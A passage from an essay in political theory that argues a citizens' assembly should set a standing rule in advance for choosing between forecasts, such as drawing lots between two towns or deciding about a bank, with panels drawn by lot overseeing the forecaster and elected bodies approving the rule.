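Most of these difficulties disappear if the assembly sets a standing rule before any particular forecast is due. It can then take eight months and meet in public, because there are no candidate forecasts to leak. Its members are also less likely to know which towns or banks the rule will affect.

The rule could be to remove the bad forecasts and then draw lots among the rest. The assembly would have to decide whose opinion counts when the forecaster removes a forecast, how large a minority can block a removal, and whether a larger town should have better odds in the draw. These are questions of value on which the forecaster has no special expertise, and a varied group of residents could answer them at least as well.

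A standing rule can't take account of reasons nobody foresaw. If Westport's largest employer closed a week before the draw, an assembly deciding that case could respond, but a rule that gave Westport a 40% chance would still give it 40%. The assembly could allow exceptions, but then somebody would have to judge when one applied, and supporters of the weaker town would always ask for one.

The forecaster would still have to apply the rule, and could cheat by leaving a self-consistent forecast off the list. The impartial guardians of Delannoi and colleagues would be useful here. A small panel drawn by lot, with its own technical advisers, could compare the list with rival forecasters' estimates and watch the draw. For the two towns, it should do this before the announcement to catch mistakes in time, despite some risk of a leak. For a bank, it would be safer for the panel to inspect the records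 afterwards, although that would be too late to help the depositors.

The assembly's rule should go to an elected body for approval, and perhaps to a referendum. That would answer much of what Lafont and Lever object to, because people outside the assembly could vote out the politicians who adopted the rule. It is also closer to what people wanted in Goldberg and colleagues' survey. The politicians should be ready to accept the assembly's advice before they ask for it, since the Irish experiment suggests that they would gain little by asking for advice and then ignoring it.

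But if the members all come from Eastport and Westport, the Eastport majority could adopt a rule that the larger town always wins. Drawing the assembly from the whole country would be better, because most members couldn't tell whether their own town would be the larger or the smaller one the next time an industry had to choose between two towns.
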